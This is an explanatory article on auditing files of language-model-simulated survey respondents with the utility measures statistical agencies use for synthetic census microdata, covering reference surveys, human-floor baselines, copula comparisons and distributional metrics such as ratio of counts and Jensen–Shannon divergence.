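# Auditing language models that simulate survey populations with the utility measures used for synthetic census data

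## How agencies judge synthetic records, and what simulated respondents are

Microdata are data with one record per person or household, unlike published tables. National statistical agencies collect them in censuses and surveys under a promise of confidentiality, which limits who can see them. Synthetic microdata are artificial records that can stand in for the confidential ones. To make them, an agency fits a statistical model to the real records and draws new records from it. A synthetic file is useful only if analyzing it gives much the same results as analyzing the real data. Statisticians call this agreement the file's utility and have developed measures of it.

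Language models now produce records of the same shape. A researcher describes a person in a prompt, asks the model to answer a questionnaire as that person, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. Each complete set of answers is a simulated respondent, and a file of them looks like survey microdata. Social scientists have tried such files in many fields. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) notes that Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics market synthetic participants or panels as a supplement to human respondents or a replacement for them. The agencies' measures can be calculated for these files with little change, but the scores need more careful interpretation because a prompted language model differs from an agency's generator in ways that affect what a good or bad score means.

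### Why agencies make artificial records

The statistician Donald Rubin proposed fully synthetic data in 1993 as a way to share microdata without revealing anyone's answers. According to Drechsler and Haensch's *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, the first applications appeared around the turn of the century, and the approach gained most of its momentum in the last ten years.

Agencies already had other ways to share data, but each has drawbacks. Most release a random sample of their census records, usually under 10%, after suppressing or grouping the sensitive values. Little, Elliot and Allmendinger (2022), in *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data*, point out that agencies may have to suppress or group more values as intruders become more sophisticated, which makes the data less useful for research. A synthetic file contains no real person's record, so it can include details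 such as income or small areas that an agency would otherwise hide. The other established route is a secure facility, where approved researchers work without internet access and staff check every result before it leaves. Raab (2026), in *It does what it says on the tin*, says the application process can be long and difficult, and lists four possible uses for a synthetic file, which are replacing the real data, planning a study, teaching, and writing code while waiting for access.

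Agencies rarely permit the ambitious use of synthetic records, which is to replace the original ones. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers explore the synthetic file but almost always obtain their final results from the original records, a step known as the gold-standard analysis. In the UK, Raab found only a few synthetic files that people could use outside a secure facility for anything beyond code development, and two of the main examples come with extensive warnings that their results may differ from the real ones. Agencies hesitate to let anyone publish from synthetic records even though they fitted their models to the real ones, which is a reason for caution when a vendor offers simulated respondents as a substitute for a survey.

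Software usually builds such a file one variable at a time. It draws the first variable, say age, from a distribution fitted to the real ages. It then fits a model that predicts marital status from age in the real records, and uses that model to draw a marital status for each invented person. Occupation is predicted from both, and so on through the questionnaire. An error in one variable can therefore affect the variables predicted from it. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2017), in *Guidelines for Producing Useful Synthetic Data*, tried this method on the 1901 census of Scotland, assuming that the square root of age follows a normal distribution. A few of the invented people were over 100, some almost 200 years old, and because marital status depended on age, the file also had too many single people. A better model of age corrected the age distribution.

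### General and specific utility

To define the terms, suppose 100 people say whether they voted in the last election and whether they follow politics closely, and two synthetic files are meant to reproduce their answers.

| | Real survey | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted, follows politics | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| Voted, does not follow politics | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Did not vote, follows politics | 5 | 20 | 0 |
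| Did not vote, does not follow politics | 35 | 20 | 40 |
| **All who voted** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **All who follow politics** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last two rows give the marginals. A marginal is the distribution of answers to a single question. The four rows above them give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers occurs in the same person. Both artificial files reproduce the marginals exactly. In File A, however, interest in politics is unrelated to voting, since 60% of those who follow politics voted and so did 60% of those who don't. Anyone who knew the two totals could produce File A by drawing each answer independently at random. In File B the association is too strong, and everyone who follows politics voted.

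General utility is the overall similarity of the artificial and real data, with no particular analysis in mind. A crude measure of it here is the number of the 100 people who would have to move to another row for the file to match the survey, which is 30 for File A and 10 for File B. Specific utility is how closely a given table, query or regression on the artificial data matches the same one on the real data. For example, the gap in turnout between people who follow politics and people who do not is 60 percentage points in the survey, zero in File A and 80 in File B, so File B is again closer. But a campaign looking for people who follow politics but don't vote would find too many in File A and none in File B. Someone who only needs the turnout rate could use either file.

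*Utility Evaluation* (2026), a chapter of teaching notes on synthetic data, warns that a file can reproduce every marginal distribution and still fail to capture the joint distribution. According to the chapter, general measures help the people who make synthetic files check their methods, while users can use specific measures to check whether a file will support a particular analysis.

Agencies need general utility measures because they seldom know what users will do with a file. Snoke and colleagues add that staff who know which regression a user plans to run may build the synthesis around it. The user will then find support for the planned model and no sign of the interactions it omits, because nobody put them into the file. High specific utility on the expected analysis can therefore give false reassurance. The same worry applies to a simulation tuned until it reproduces one well-known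 result.

### From placeholder files to replicas

Synthetic files vary widely in how much of the real data they preserve. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) proposed a six-level scale for this in a working paper on a pilot project.

| Level | What the file keeps | Intended use | Analytic value | Disclosure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structural | Variable names and formats | Basic code testing | None | None |
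| 2. Valid | Also plausible combinations within a record (no employed infants) | Advanced code testing | None | Minimal |
| 3. Plausible | Also the marginals, where possible | Extended code testing | Minimal | Non-negligible |
| 4. Multivariate plausible | Also some relationships, loosely | Teaching, trying out methods | Some | High |
| 5. Multivariate detailed | Relationships more closely, for example in small areas and households | Teaching, trying out methods | Some | Very high |
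| 6. Replica | Joint distributions, patterns of missing answers, local geography | Use in place of the real data | High | Extremely high |

Files near the top of this table are called low-fidelity data. *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* (Raab, McCall and Cavin, 2025) describes two ways to make them. The first uses only the documentation, which gives the names of the variables and the values they can take. The second draws each column independently from its real marginal, as in File A. With the second method, users can expect one-variable tables to resemble the real ones, but not other tables or regressions. Such files are useful for getting to know the variables and developing code. Training researchers requires at least moderate fidelity, and planning an analysis requires the highest possible, since early exploration can influence the final result. Several UK bodies nonetheless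 want data holders to release low-fidelity files first, because they are easier to make and safer to publish.

Raab describes high-fidelity synthetic data as data that lead an analyst to the same conclusions as the real data would. The example uses census records for 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh in 1901, with eleven variables each. Raab rounded the counts in all 55 two-way tables of those variables to protect small groups, then fitted a model to the tables. The synthetic data agreed well with the census on single variables and pairs, but less well on a few three-way tables, mostly ones involving sex and age. In the census, the age structure of household heads depended on the combination of sex and marital status, and a model built from pairs cannot capture a three-way pattern. Raab also ran a regression on both files to predict which households kept servants. The overall conclusions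 were the same, although the confidence intervals of the estimates overlapped by only 68% on average.

If the maker of a file of simulated respondents has compared only its single-question totals with a real survey, and they match, the file has passed a test that a level 3 file on the ONS scale passes by construction. That is a low standard for data that someone intends to analyse. The scale may not suit simulated respondents, because each level keeps roughly what the previous levels kept and adds something, while a language model need not reproduce these properties in that order. It could get the link between church attendance and conservatism about right and the share of churchgoers badly wrong. Cummins generated answers to two psychological scales under 252 combinations of model, settings and prompt, and found that combinations which did well on one criterion often did poorly on another,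 so a simulated file needs a separate test for each level.

### How a language model fills in a survey

The researcher starts with a profile that gives a person's age, sex, education, income, and perhaps party and religion. The profile often comes from a real survey participant, so the researcher can compare the simulated answers with that person's own. The researcher writes the profile into the prompt as a list or a short life story, adds a question with its answer options, and records the model's reply. Repeating this for every question gives one row of data, and doing so for every profile gives a file.

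Small decisions inside this loop have a considerable effect on the joint distribution. The whole questionnaire can go into one prompt, or each question can go into a separate one. If the questions are separate and each prompt leaves out the model's earlier replies, any association between two answers in the same row has to come through the profile. Real people's answers are also associated for reasons that no short profile records, such as temperament or a past dispute with the tax office.

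Argyle and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Out of One, Many* and called it "silicon sampling". Researchers still call the resulting file a silicon sample. Argyle's team gave the language model GPT-3 backstories that matched participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. Over three presidential elections, simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94, though the model did worse on political independents.

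Another study in *Out of One, Many* examined associations between answers to twelve ANES questions on matters like church attendance, ideology, patriotism and turnout. It computed Cramér's V, a measure of association between categorical answers that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), for each pair of questions. The simulated values differed from the human ones by only 0.026 on average. But this is an average of signed differences, which makes the match look closer than it is, because an association that is too strong in one pair can cancel one that is too weak in another. When Cummins reanalyzed the original GPT-3 answers, the match was still respectable, but the mean absolute difference was 0.05, about twice as large, and the correlation between the human and simulated associations was 0.72.

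The bigger reservation is that GPT-3 had real answers to work from in this study. As *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, it predicted a person's answer to one question from that person's real answers to all the others. The analysis then paired each generated answer with the real ones, so one side of every association came from a human being. A model that simulates a whole respondent from a demographic profile has no real answers to work from, so the published closeness is weak evidence of how well a file of such respondents would perform.

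The result also depended on how the simulation was set up. Cummins repeated the exercise on 500 ANES participants, using 66 combinations of four newer models and various prompts and settings. Among the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers, the correlation between human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original 0.72 falls within that range, which is wide enough to support either enthusiasm or scepticism. The original study is best read as the origin of the method, and is weak evidence about any model in use today.

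### What changes when the measures move to simulated respondents

An agency fits its generator to the very records that it later uses for the comparison. A prompted language model has usually had no such fitting to the reference survey, meaning the real person-level answers against which an auditor compares the simulated ones. It works from general training text and a profile. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, a paper from Statistics Netherlands, define synthetic data as records from a statistical model estimated on real microdata, and on that definition most simulated respondents do not qualify. (The terms are in some disorder. The ONS would reserve "synthetic" for its first two levels, which the Dutch authors would mostly exclude.)

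Some agency scores have a built-in benchmark, the value expected if the synthesis model is correct and has been fitted to the original data. That benchmark does not apply to a prompted model, which has not been fitted to those data. A fairer one is the human floor, the score that one sample of real people gets when compared with another. Without that fitting, an auditor also cannot assume that any feature of the simulated data is right, including the marginals, which an agency's generator usually gets nearly right. Models trained on survey responses are an intermediate case. They are closer to an agency's generator, and an auditor should test them on answers held out of training.

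The agency also holds the real records, so before release it can compute any measure, find the table the synthetic data reproduce worst, and repair the model. Outside users of its files cannot do this, as the ONS acknowledges, but they can often ask for a final run on the real records. People who simulate a survey often do so because they have no real answers to the questions of interest, so they can neither check their results this way nor ask for a final run. They can audit the simulation only where a reference survey exists.

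Agencies give up some utility to protect privacy. UNECE's *Methods for creating synthetic data* (2023), a United Nations guide for statistical offices, recommends weighing a file's analytic value against an acceptable risk of disclosure, which depends largely on who will have access. A file that matches the original too well may reveal facts about real people. Agencies therefore deliberately make their files less accurate. Raab rounds the counts, and the staff of the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links census records over time, delete synthetic records that match a unique real one. Unless the prompts or training data contain confidential answers, an auditor of simulated respondents has no reason to reward such changes or accept a mediocre score to protect privacy.

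Little and colleagues report results in a way that also works for simulated respondents. They compare a synthetic file with random samples of the real data to find what sample size would be equally useful and what size would be equally risky. A file might, for instance, equal a 20% sample in utility and a 10% sample in risk. An auditor of simulated respondents can leave out risk and estimate how many real interviews would be as useful as the simulated file.

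## Preparing the comparison: reference survey, prompts and baselines

Most of the choices that make an audit fair come before scoring. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is one of the fuller published examples. It used a 2020 survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees completed a 68-item questionnaire on attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. The researchers gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had the models answer in their place. Their combined score runs from 0 to 1 and has five components, covering single-question distributions, correlations between questions, the internal consistency of a scale, an indirect effect, and differences between demographic groups.

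### Choosing the reference survey

The reference survey must contain the same people's answers to all the questions under study. Published tables are not enough, because they rarely cross-tabulate more than two or three questions. Two separate surveys of the same population are also insufficient, because nobody knows how the people in one would have answered the other.

A recent or obscure survey is a better test than a famous one, because a model may have memorized the famous survey's published results and could do much worse on new questions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates models by the number of real interviews that would give equally accurate answer shares. Claude Fable 5.2 matched the accuracy of 345 interviews on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a heavily studied US survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. The paper suggests memorization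 as a possible reason. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked for memorization by asking each model to recite the Lithuanian questionnaire, and no model recalled more than 4.7% of the items nearly word for word. This suggests that the models had not memorized most of the wording, but their training data could still have included English descriptions of typical results.

An audit should apply the survey's weights to both the real and the simulated answers, or to neither. Most surveys reach some groups more easily than others and give each respondent a weight to correct for this. Suppose half the respondents are under 40, but only 30% of the population is. If 60% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones favour a policy, support is 50% unweighted and 46% weighted. A perfect simulation that copies the respondents' profiles one for one will also show about 50% before weighting. An auditor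 who compares that with the published, weighted 46% will find an error that isn't there.

In *"Minus-One" Data Prediction Generates Synthetic Census Data with Good Crosstabulation Fidelity*, Press (2024) ignored the survey weights on 292,919 Texan records from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. This is reasonable for testing a generator against a file, but to test how well it describes Texas, an auditor needs a reference that represents the population. Mathur, Si and Reiter's method for agencies' synthetic files uses the weights to expand a survey into an artificial population, then takes simple random samples from it. A rougher version resamples respondents with probability proportional to their weights. It repeats people with large weights, so the new file holds less information than its row count suggests.

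An audit also needs a rule for missing answers. Dropping everyone who skipped a question can remove much of the sample. If 3% of people skip each of 20 questions, independently, only 54% answer them all, and those people may not be typical. Little and colleagues kept the missing values in their census files. In a simulation, "don't know" and "refused" can count as ordinary answers, provided the prompt offers them to the model. Some files also contain answers that the agency filled in. The American Community Survey flags these, and Press treated them like any others, but an auditor measuring associations between answers should probably exclude them, because the agency's prediction method may have produced part of the association.

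### Real profiles or invented people

*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks. In partial attribute simulation, the model receives some of a real person's characteristics and predicts the missing ones. In full attribute simulation, it produces whole records, including age and income, given at most some summary figures about the population.

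Only full simulation tests demographic structure. If the profiles come from the survey, the simulated file has the right number of divorced women over 60 because the researcher supplied them, and the auditor should not credit the model for it. A file with ten profile columns and ten answer columns has 190 pairs of columns. Forty-five of them, or 24%, pair two profile columns and match the survey regardless of what the model generates. Only the other 145 pairs, which include at least one generated answer, are worth scoring.

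Real profiles still suit most audits, because the auditor can compare the simulated answers with those of the same people. A run with no profile is also worth adding. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried several levels of detail and found that a full eleven-field profile raised the combined score by 0.18 on average over no profile. The gain was uneven, as the average score was 0.67 with only gender and age, 0.61 after they added role and education, and 0.70 with the full profile. Three of the models scored almost the same with the full profile as with none, so their scores are poor evidence that they were simulating those particular employees.

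Full simulation also produced more malformed records in Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and two small Llama models. Newer models seldom produce malformed records when they work from profiles. In the Lithuanian study, 99.2% of the 22,291 calls that reached a model without a technical error returned a complete set of valid answers. An auditor should still report how many records failed and which profiles they belonged to, because dropping them changes the sample.

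### One call or several, and one draw per person

If the whole questionnaire goes in a single call, the model can keep its answers consistent, perhaps more consistent than a person's would be, which it can't do with a separate call for each question. However, the model also sees every question before it answers any, unlike a respondent to an online survey that presents one page at a time. A compromise is to ask the questions in order and include the earlier replies in each prompt.

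Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared giving the questionnaire in one, three and twelve calls, using five models and 30 profiles. Splitting it into three moved the scale averages by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, compared with about 0.09 that they attribute to random variation between runs. With twelve calls, one model's answers moved by 1.26. They conclude that splitting the questionnaire makes the simulated person less consistent, and they prefer a single call. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it shows that the number of calls matters but not which number gives answers closest to those of real people. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English also moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, against 0.05 between repeated runs, so the prompt should use the language in which people took the survey.

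Because a model's answers vary from one call to the next, averaging several answers for each simulated person is a mistake in an audit of microdata. It may preserve the totals, but it removes the differences between people with the same profile. Suppose that for a certain profile a model answers 4 ("agree") six times in ten and 2 ("disagree") four times in ten. One draw per person gives a mixture of 4s and 2s. The mean of many draws is 3.2 for everyone with that profile, which rounds to 3, an answer the model never gave.

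Averaging across models does similar damage. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models for each profile, the resulting file scored 0.56, below the worst single model at 0.59. Averaging damages even real answers, as one of their baselines, which averages and rounds the answers of the five real employees with the most similar profiles, scored only 0.07 on correlations.

Extra draws are useful if they stay in separate files. The auditor can put everyone's first answers in one file and everyone's second answers in another, score each file, and average the scores. Little and colleagues did this with five synthetic files for each generator setting. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, should be the same for every file, because a high setting adds spread that can be mistaken for real disagreement.

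### Matching sample sizes and fixing the plan

Small samples get worse scores than large ones even when every record is real. If 10% of the population gives a certain combination of answers, a sample of 100 people will contain about 10 who do, give or take 3, and a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100, give or take 9 or 10. Agencies often score such counts with the ratio of counts (ROC), which divides the smaller of the real and artificial counts by the larger and averages the result over the cells of a table. A shortfall of that size gives a ratio of 0.70 in the small sample and 0.91 in the large one. Converting counts to percentages adjusts for differences in file size but does not remove this noise.

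Very small samples also hide real differences between generators. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored a statistical generator and the best language model on three components at various sample sizes. Both scored 0.69 with 10 respondents, but with 200 the statistical generator reached 0.82 and the language model 0.74.

The auditor should now write down the measures, their weights and the pass marks. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2025) reports that there is no agreed standard set of measures for synthetic data and that many thresholds depend on the intended use. An auditor could therefore choose a flattering combination after seeing the results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their analysis plan before the first model call. Under their planned weights, the best language model and a statistical baseline were level, but weights that favoured the indirect effect and group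 differences would have put the model ahead by 0.80 to 0.70. Prompt settings could also be chosen afterwards to flatter a model. Allowing six models more reasoning raised the scores of three and lowered those of the other three.

A sensible pass mark for most measures is a value that samples of real people usually reach. Logical rules don't need this calibration. For example, Thees and colleagues count households that consist only of children, which cannot occur in their survey, so the count should be zero.

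### Building the human floor

If the reference survey has 3,000 people, an auditor who wants a human floor can randomly divide them into three groups of 1,000, keeping members of the same household together.

1. Group A serves as the reference.
2. The model receives the profiles of group B, and the auditor compares its answers with those of group A.
3. The auditor compares the real answers of group B with group A in the same way. This gives the human floor.
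4. Group C is for fitting statistical baselines.

The simulated respondents and the real people in group B have the same profiles and sample size, so only the source of the answers differs. Repeating the human comparison over several hundred random divisions requires no new data and shows how much the floor varies by chance. The auditor might, for example, set the pass mark at the score that 95% of the divisions exceed.

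Press used another method, the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the real records with replacement. The tables of the new sample differ a little from the original ones, and Press treats those differences as the smallest that any synthetic file could be expected to achieve. This is slightly too strict for a prompted language model, because a bootstrap sample differs from the original through one round of sampling error, while two independent samples of people differ through two. For a 10% answer in samples of 1,000, the typical difference is 0.9 percentage points with the bootstrap and 1.3 between two independent samples. A language model that had never seen the survey but simulated the population perfectly would typically differ from it by 1.3 points.

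*NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle*, Howarth's presentation of benchmarks by the US standards institute, lists two useful sanity checks: the complete real data and a complete set of withheld real data. Comparing the real data with themselves should give a perfect score, and anything less means there is a mistake in the code. Comparing them with the withheld data gives the human floor.

The floor differs between measures, so a single pass mark for all of them makes little sense. In the Lithuanian study, the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.996 on single-question distributions, 0.92 on correlations and 0.71 on the indirect effect, for a combined 0.89. Another comparison, in which 53 employees stood in for the simulated sample, gave a combined 0.83, which is lower partly because the sample was smaller. The 0.89 is probably slightly too high, because the reference was all 263 employees,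 including the 100 being tested. Using three separate groups avoids that overlap, but a survey of 263 people is too small to divide comfortably.

### Independent draws and the Gaussian copula

The simplest baseline draws every answer independently from its real marginal, as in File A of the voting example. Apart from sampling error, this file must pass any test of single-question totals. Because it has no built-in associations between answers, it must also fail any test of associations where the real answers are associated, and a test that it passes there is faulty.

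This check exposes a weakness in the Lithuanian score. The file of independent draws scored 0.997 on distributions and 0.01 on correlations, as expected, but it scored 0.67 on the indirect effect, where real people scored 0.71. This component tests whether attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. The effect is 0.16 in the human data, and the formula deducts the size of the error divided by 0.5, so a file with no effect at all loses only 0.32 points. A high score on this component is therefore hardly evidence that a language model reproduces the effect.

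A Gaussian copula is a harder baseline to beat. It reproduces each question's marginal distribution and the rank correlations between questions without a language model. For the voting example, it works as follows.

1. Give each invented person a hidden score for voting and another for interest in politics, both from a normal distribution.
2. Cut the voting scores so that 60% of people count as voters, and the interest scores so that 50% follow politics.
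3. Choose the correlation between the hidden scores that reproduces the real association. A correlation of about 0.84 makes 45 people in 100 both vote and follow politics, as in the survey. A correlation of zero gives 30, which is File A again.

With more questions, the copula has one such correlation for every pair. It will pass single-question tests and most tests on pairs of ordered answers. It misses associations that change direction, such as high turnout on the far left and far right and low turnout in the middle, because the rank correlation is close to zero. Answers without a natural order, like region or religion, need separate treatment. A copula cannot reproduce patterns that exist only among three or more answers. Suppose half of all people say yes to each of three questions and no two answers are associated, but everyone says yes to either exactly one question or all three. Every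 pairwise correlation is zero, so the copula puts 12.5% of people in each of the eight possible combinations, four of which never occur in this population.

| Comparison file | Single-question totals | Pairs of answers | Patterns among three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real people | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Independent draws | Pass | Fail if the answers are associated | Fail |
| Gaussian copula | Pass | Pass if the association runs in one direction | Fail unless the pairs account for the pattern |

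The auditor should fit the copula to people outside the test sample. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted one to all 263 employees, it scored 0.94, higher than the real answers of the 100 employees in the test sample. When fitted only to the other 163 employees, it scored 0.82, about the same as the best language model's 0.81. Even this copula had some advantage, because those 163 people made up 62% of the reference. Fitting it on group C and scoring it against group A would remove that advantage.

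Comparing the language model with a copula may be unfair, because the model sees only a profile while the copula is fitted to real answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore also gave a copula the eleven profile fields. In cross-validation it did no better than the ordinary copula (0.93), which suggests that the profiles contain little information about these particular answers. The comparison is still somewhat unfair, since nobody can fit a copula to questions that no one has asked. A tie with the copula means that the language model adds little where a survey already exists. For new questions, it is fairer to compare the model with simpler guesses. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* finds that assuming equal shares for every answer option is worth 4 interviews, using the average of real answers to other questions with the same options is worth 8, and using another population's answers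 to the same question is worth 10.

### Utility as a number of interviews

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret when deciding whether to use a file, so the sample-size comparison by Little and colleagues is helpful. They tested it on census records from four countries, with 15 to 25 variables each. They drew samples of 22 sizes from each real file, from 0.1% to 99%, and repeated every draw 100 times. They scored each sample and each synthetic file against the full real file.

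Their utility score is the average of the ROC for one-way tables, the ROC for two-way tables, and the confidence interval overlap (CIO), which measures how much the intervals for regression estimates from the two files overlap. The regressions predicted marital status and housing tenure. The score excludes pMSE, a measure of how well a classifier can separate two files, because that test doesn't suit samples that are part of the real file.

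The table compares three generators by the size of the sample of real records that each synthetic file matched in utility. Synthpop builds records one variable at a time with decision trees. DataSynthesizer uses a network of dependencies between variables and can add noise to protect privacy. CTGAN trains a neural network to produce records that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

| | UK 1991 | Canada 2011 | Fiji 2007 | Rwanda 2012 |
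|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the real file | 104,267 | 32,149 | 84,323 | 31,455 |
| Synthpop | 10–20% | 20–30% | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| DataSynthesizer, no privacy noise | 1–2% | 3–4% | 5–10% | 10–20% |
| CTGAN | 0.25–0.5% | 0.25–0.5% | 0.1–0.25% | 0.5–1% |
| DataSynthesizer, strongest privacy setting | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For the UK, CTGAN produced 104,267 records that were about as useful as 260 to 520 real ones. The percentages are relative to the files in the experiment, which were samples of a census, so the number of records is safer to apply to other settings.

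Converting scores into shares of the real data can also reverse a ranking. CTGAN scored 0.51 on the UK file and 0.43 on the Rwandan one, yet the Rwandan score corresponded to a larger share of the real data. Raw scores from different surveys are therefore hard to compare. In *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis*, Nasution, Eijkelboom and colleagues (2025) tested newer generators on census data from the same four countries and averaged the same three kinds of measure. Their best scores were 0.83 for the UK and 0.74 for Rwanda, but these don't show which file is the better substitute for its original.

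The natural unit for measuring the accuracy of simulated respondents is the number of real interviews that would be equally accurate. To find that number, the auditor draws many samples of, say, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 real people from outside the reference group, scores them all, and finds the size whose average score equals that of the simulated file. For a single yes/no question, the auditor can calculate the number directly. If the true share is 50%, a sample of *n* people has an expected squared error of 0.25/*n*. A model that estimates the share at 60% has a squared error of 0.01, which is equivalent to 25 interviews. An error of five points is equivalent to 100 interviews, and an error of one point to 2,500. Generating more simulated respondents doesn't reduce the model's error.

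*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) estimates a similar quantity with a different method. Simulating more answers narrows the confidence interval, and if the model doesn't match the population, the interval eventually becomes too narrow to be reliable. The method chooses a number of simulated answers that keeps the intervals reliable. For yes/no questions, that number measures how many human respondents the model is worth.

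An auditor should make this conversion separately for each measure. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* puts the best two models at 21 and 23 interviews on older surveys, but those figures concern answer shares on single questions. In the voting example, Files A and B both have perfect totals, which no realistic number of interviews could guarantee. Both files do worse on the turnout gap between people who follow politics and people who don't. With *n* interviews, half in each group, the expected squared error of the estimated gap is about 0.6/*n*. File B overstates the gap by 20 points, which makes it worth 15 interviews on this measure. File A misses the gap by 60 points, which makes it worth fewer than two.

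## Single-question totals and the failures they cannot show

Most published tests of simulated respondents check one question at a time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply such simulations. Thirty-five checked only the average answer to each question, eleven checked the distribution of answers to each question, and six compared simulated answers with the same people's real answers across several questions.

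Marginals are a sensible place to start because wrong marginals are an obvious fault that an auditor can find using only a published table. But the usual measures detect different faults, so relying on just one can be misleading.

### Four measures on one question

Suppose a survey offers five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table compares the real answers with three simulated files, each with 10% of its answers in the wrong place.

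| | Real people | Shifted file | Narrowed file | File with a missing option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Disagree | 20% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Agree | 20% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Strongly agree | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| **Ratio of counts** | 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| **Total variation** | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Jensen–Shannon divergence** | 0 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
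| **Ratio of standard deviations** | 1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The ratio of counts (ROC) divides the smaller of the real and simulated shares by the larger for each answer option, then averages the results. The shifted file's five options score 0.50, 0.75, 1, 0.80 and 0.67, for an average of 0.74. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) credits the idea to Taub and colleagues, who called it the ratio of estimates. Every option counts equally, however few people choose it, so a simulated share of 1% where the real one is 2% lowers the score as much as 20% in place of 40%. This makes ROC sensitive to errors in rare options, but it reflects poorly how many answers are wrong. It also barely separates the three files here.

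Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, describe it as the smallest share of answers that would have to move for the two distributions to match. In the voting example, it is the number of people out of 100 who would have to change rows. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, use the fact that no group of categories can have an error larger than the total variation. In the shifted file, 40% agree or strongly agree, compared with 30% of real people. This error of 10 points is the largest that any grouping of the options gives. Because a small total can hide an error concentrated in one category, Song and Hong also report the largest error in any single category.

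The score depends on the reference data as well as the file. Song and Hong examined a million artificial Korean profiles released by the chip company NVIDIA, and compared the share in each combination of sex, age group and province with official statistics. The total variation was 1.81 percentage points against the population register of April 2026 and 0.56 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. An auditor should report the date of the reference data and the population they cover.

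Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. KL divergence multiplies each share in the first distribution by the logarithm of its ratio to the matching share in the second, then adds up the results. It is infinite if real people choose an option that never occurs in the simulation. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this in three steps.

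1. Average the real and simulated shares for each option.
2. Calculate the KL divergence from the real shares to these averages, and from the simulated shares to the same averages.
3. Take the mean of the two results.

With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. In the file with a missing option, "strongly disagree" has a real share of 10%, a simulated share of zero and an average of 5%. That option contributes half of 0.10 × log₂(2), or 0.05, to a total of 0.057. The total is about four times the shifted file's 0.014, although the same share of answers is wrong in both files. Published scores are not always comparable, since some authors use natural logarithms and some report the square root. The shifted file's score would be 0.010 with natural logarithms and 0.12 as a square root.

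The ratio of standard deviations divides the spread of the simulated answers by the spread of the human ones. It requires answer options with a natural order, and it does not detect a shift in the average, so the shifted file almost passes. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a test of simulated consumers, pairs this ratio with the difference in means divided by the human standard deviation. That difference is 0.27 for the shifted file and zero for the narrowed file.

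### Narrowed spread

Model answers often have too little spread. Ahn and colleagues calculated the ratio for every question in four public datasets of model predictions. The median was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of them, and 0.99 for the original GPT-3 answers to the American National Election Studies. The shape of the distributions was also wrong. In the first dataset, the researchers squeezed the human answers to match the model's average and spread. The skewness of the squeezed answers still correlated at 0.75 with that of the original human answers, while the skewness of the model's answers correlated at 0.40. Stretching the model's answers to the right spread would therefore not have corrected their shape.

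*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* found too little spread in every configuration it tested, even with varied demographic profiles. Adding empirical evidence to the prompt raised the ratio of one small model's spread to the human spread from 0.34 to 0.40 in one format and from 0.35 to 0.49 in another.

Pooling answers from different periods can hide a lack of disagreement among simulated respondents. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulated a survey of chief financial officers' economic optimism over 93 quarters. Across all answers, the standard deviation was 16.2 for the model and 17.6 for the real executives, a ratio of 0.92. Within a single quarter, the ratio averaged only 0.75. The simulated executives agreed too much within a quarter, but their average opinion moved more between quarters than the real executives' did, which offset most of the missing disagreement in the pooled figures. The ratio is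 safer to calculate within each survey wave and, for similar reasons, within each demographic group.

A match on averages is even weaker evidence. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, which is unlikely to be in the models' training data. Some models matched the human averages well. But for the number of packets bought, no model matched the human distributions more closely than a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every experimental condition.

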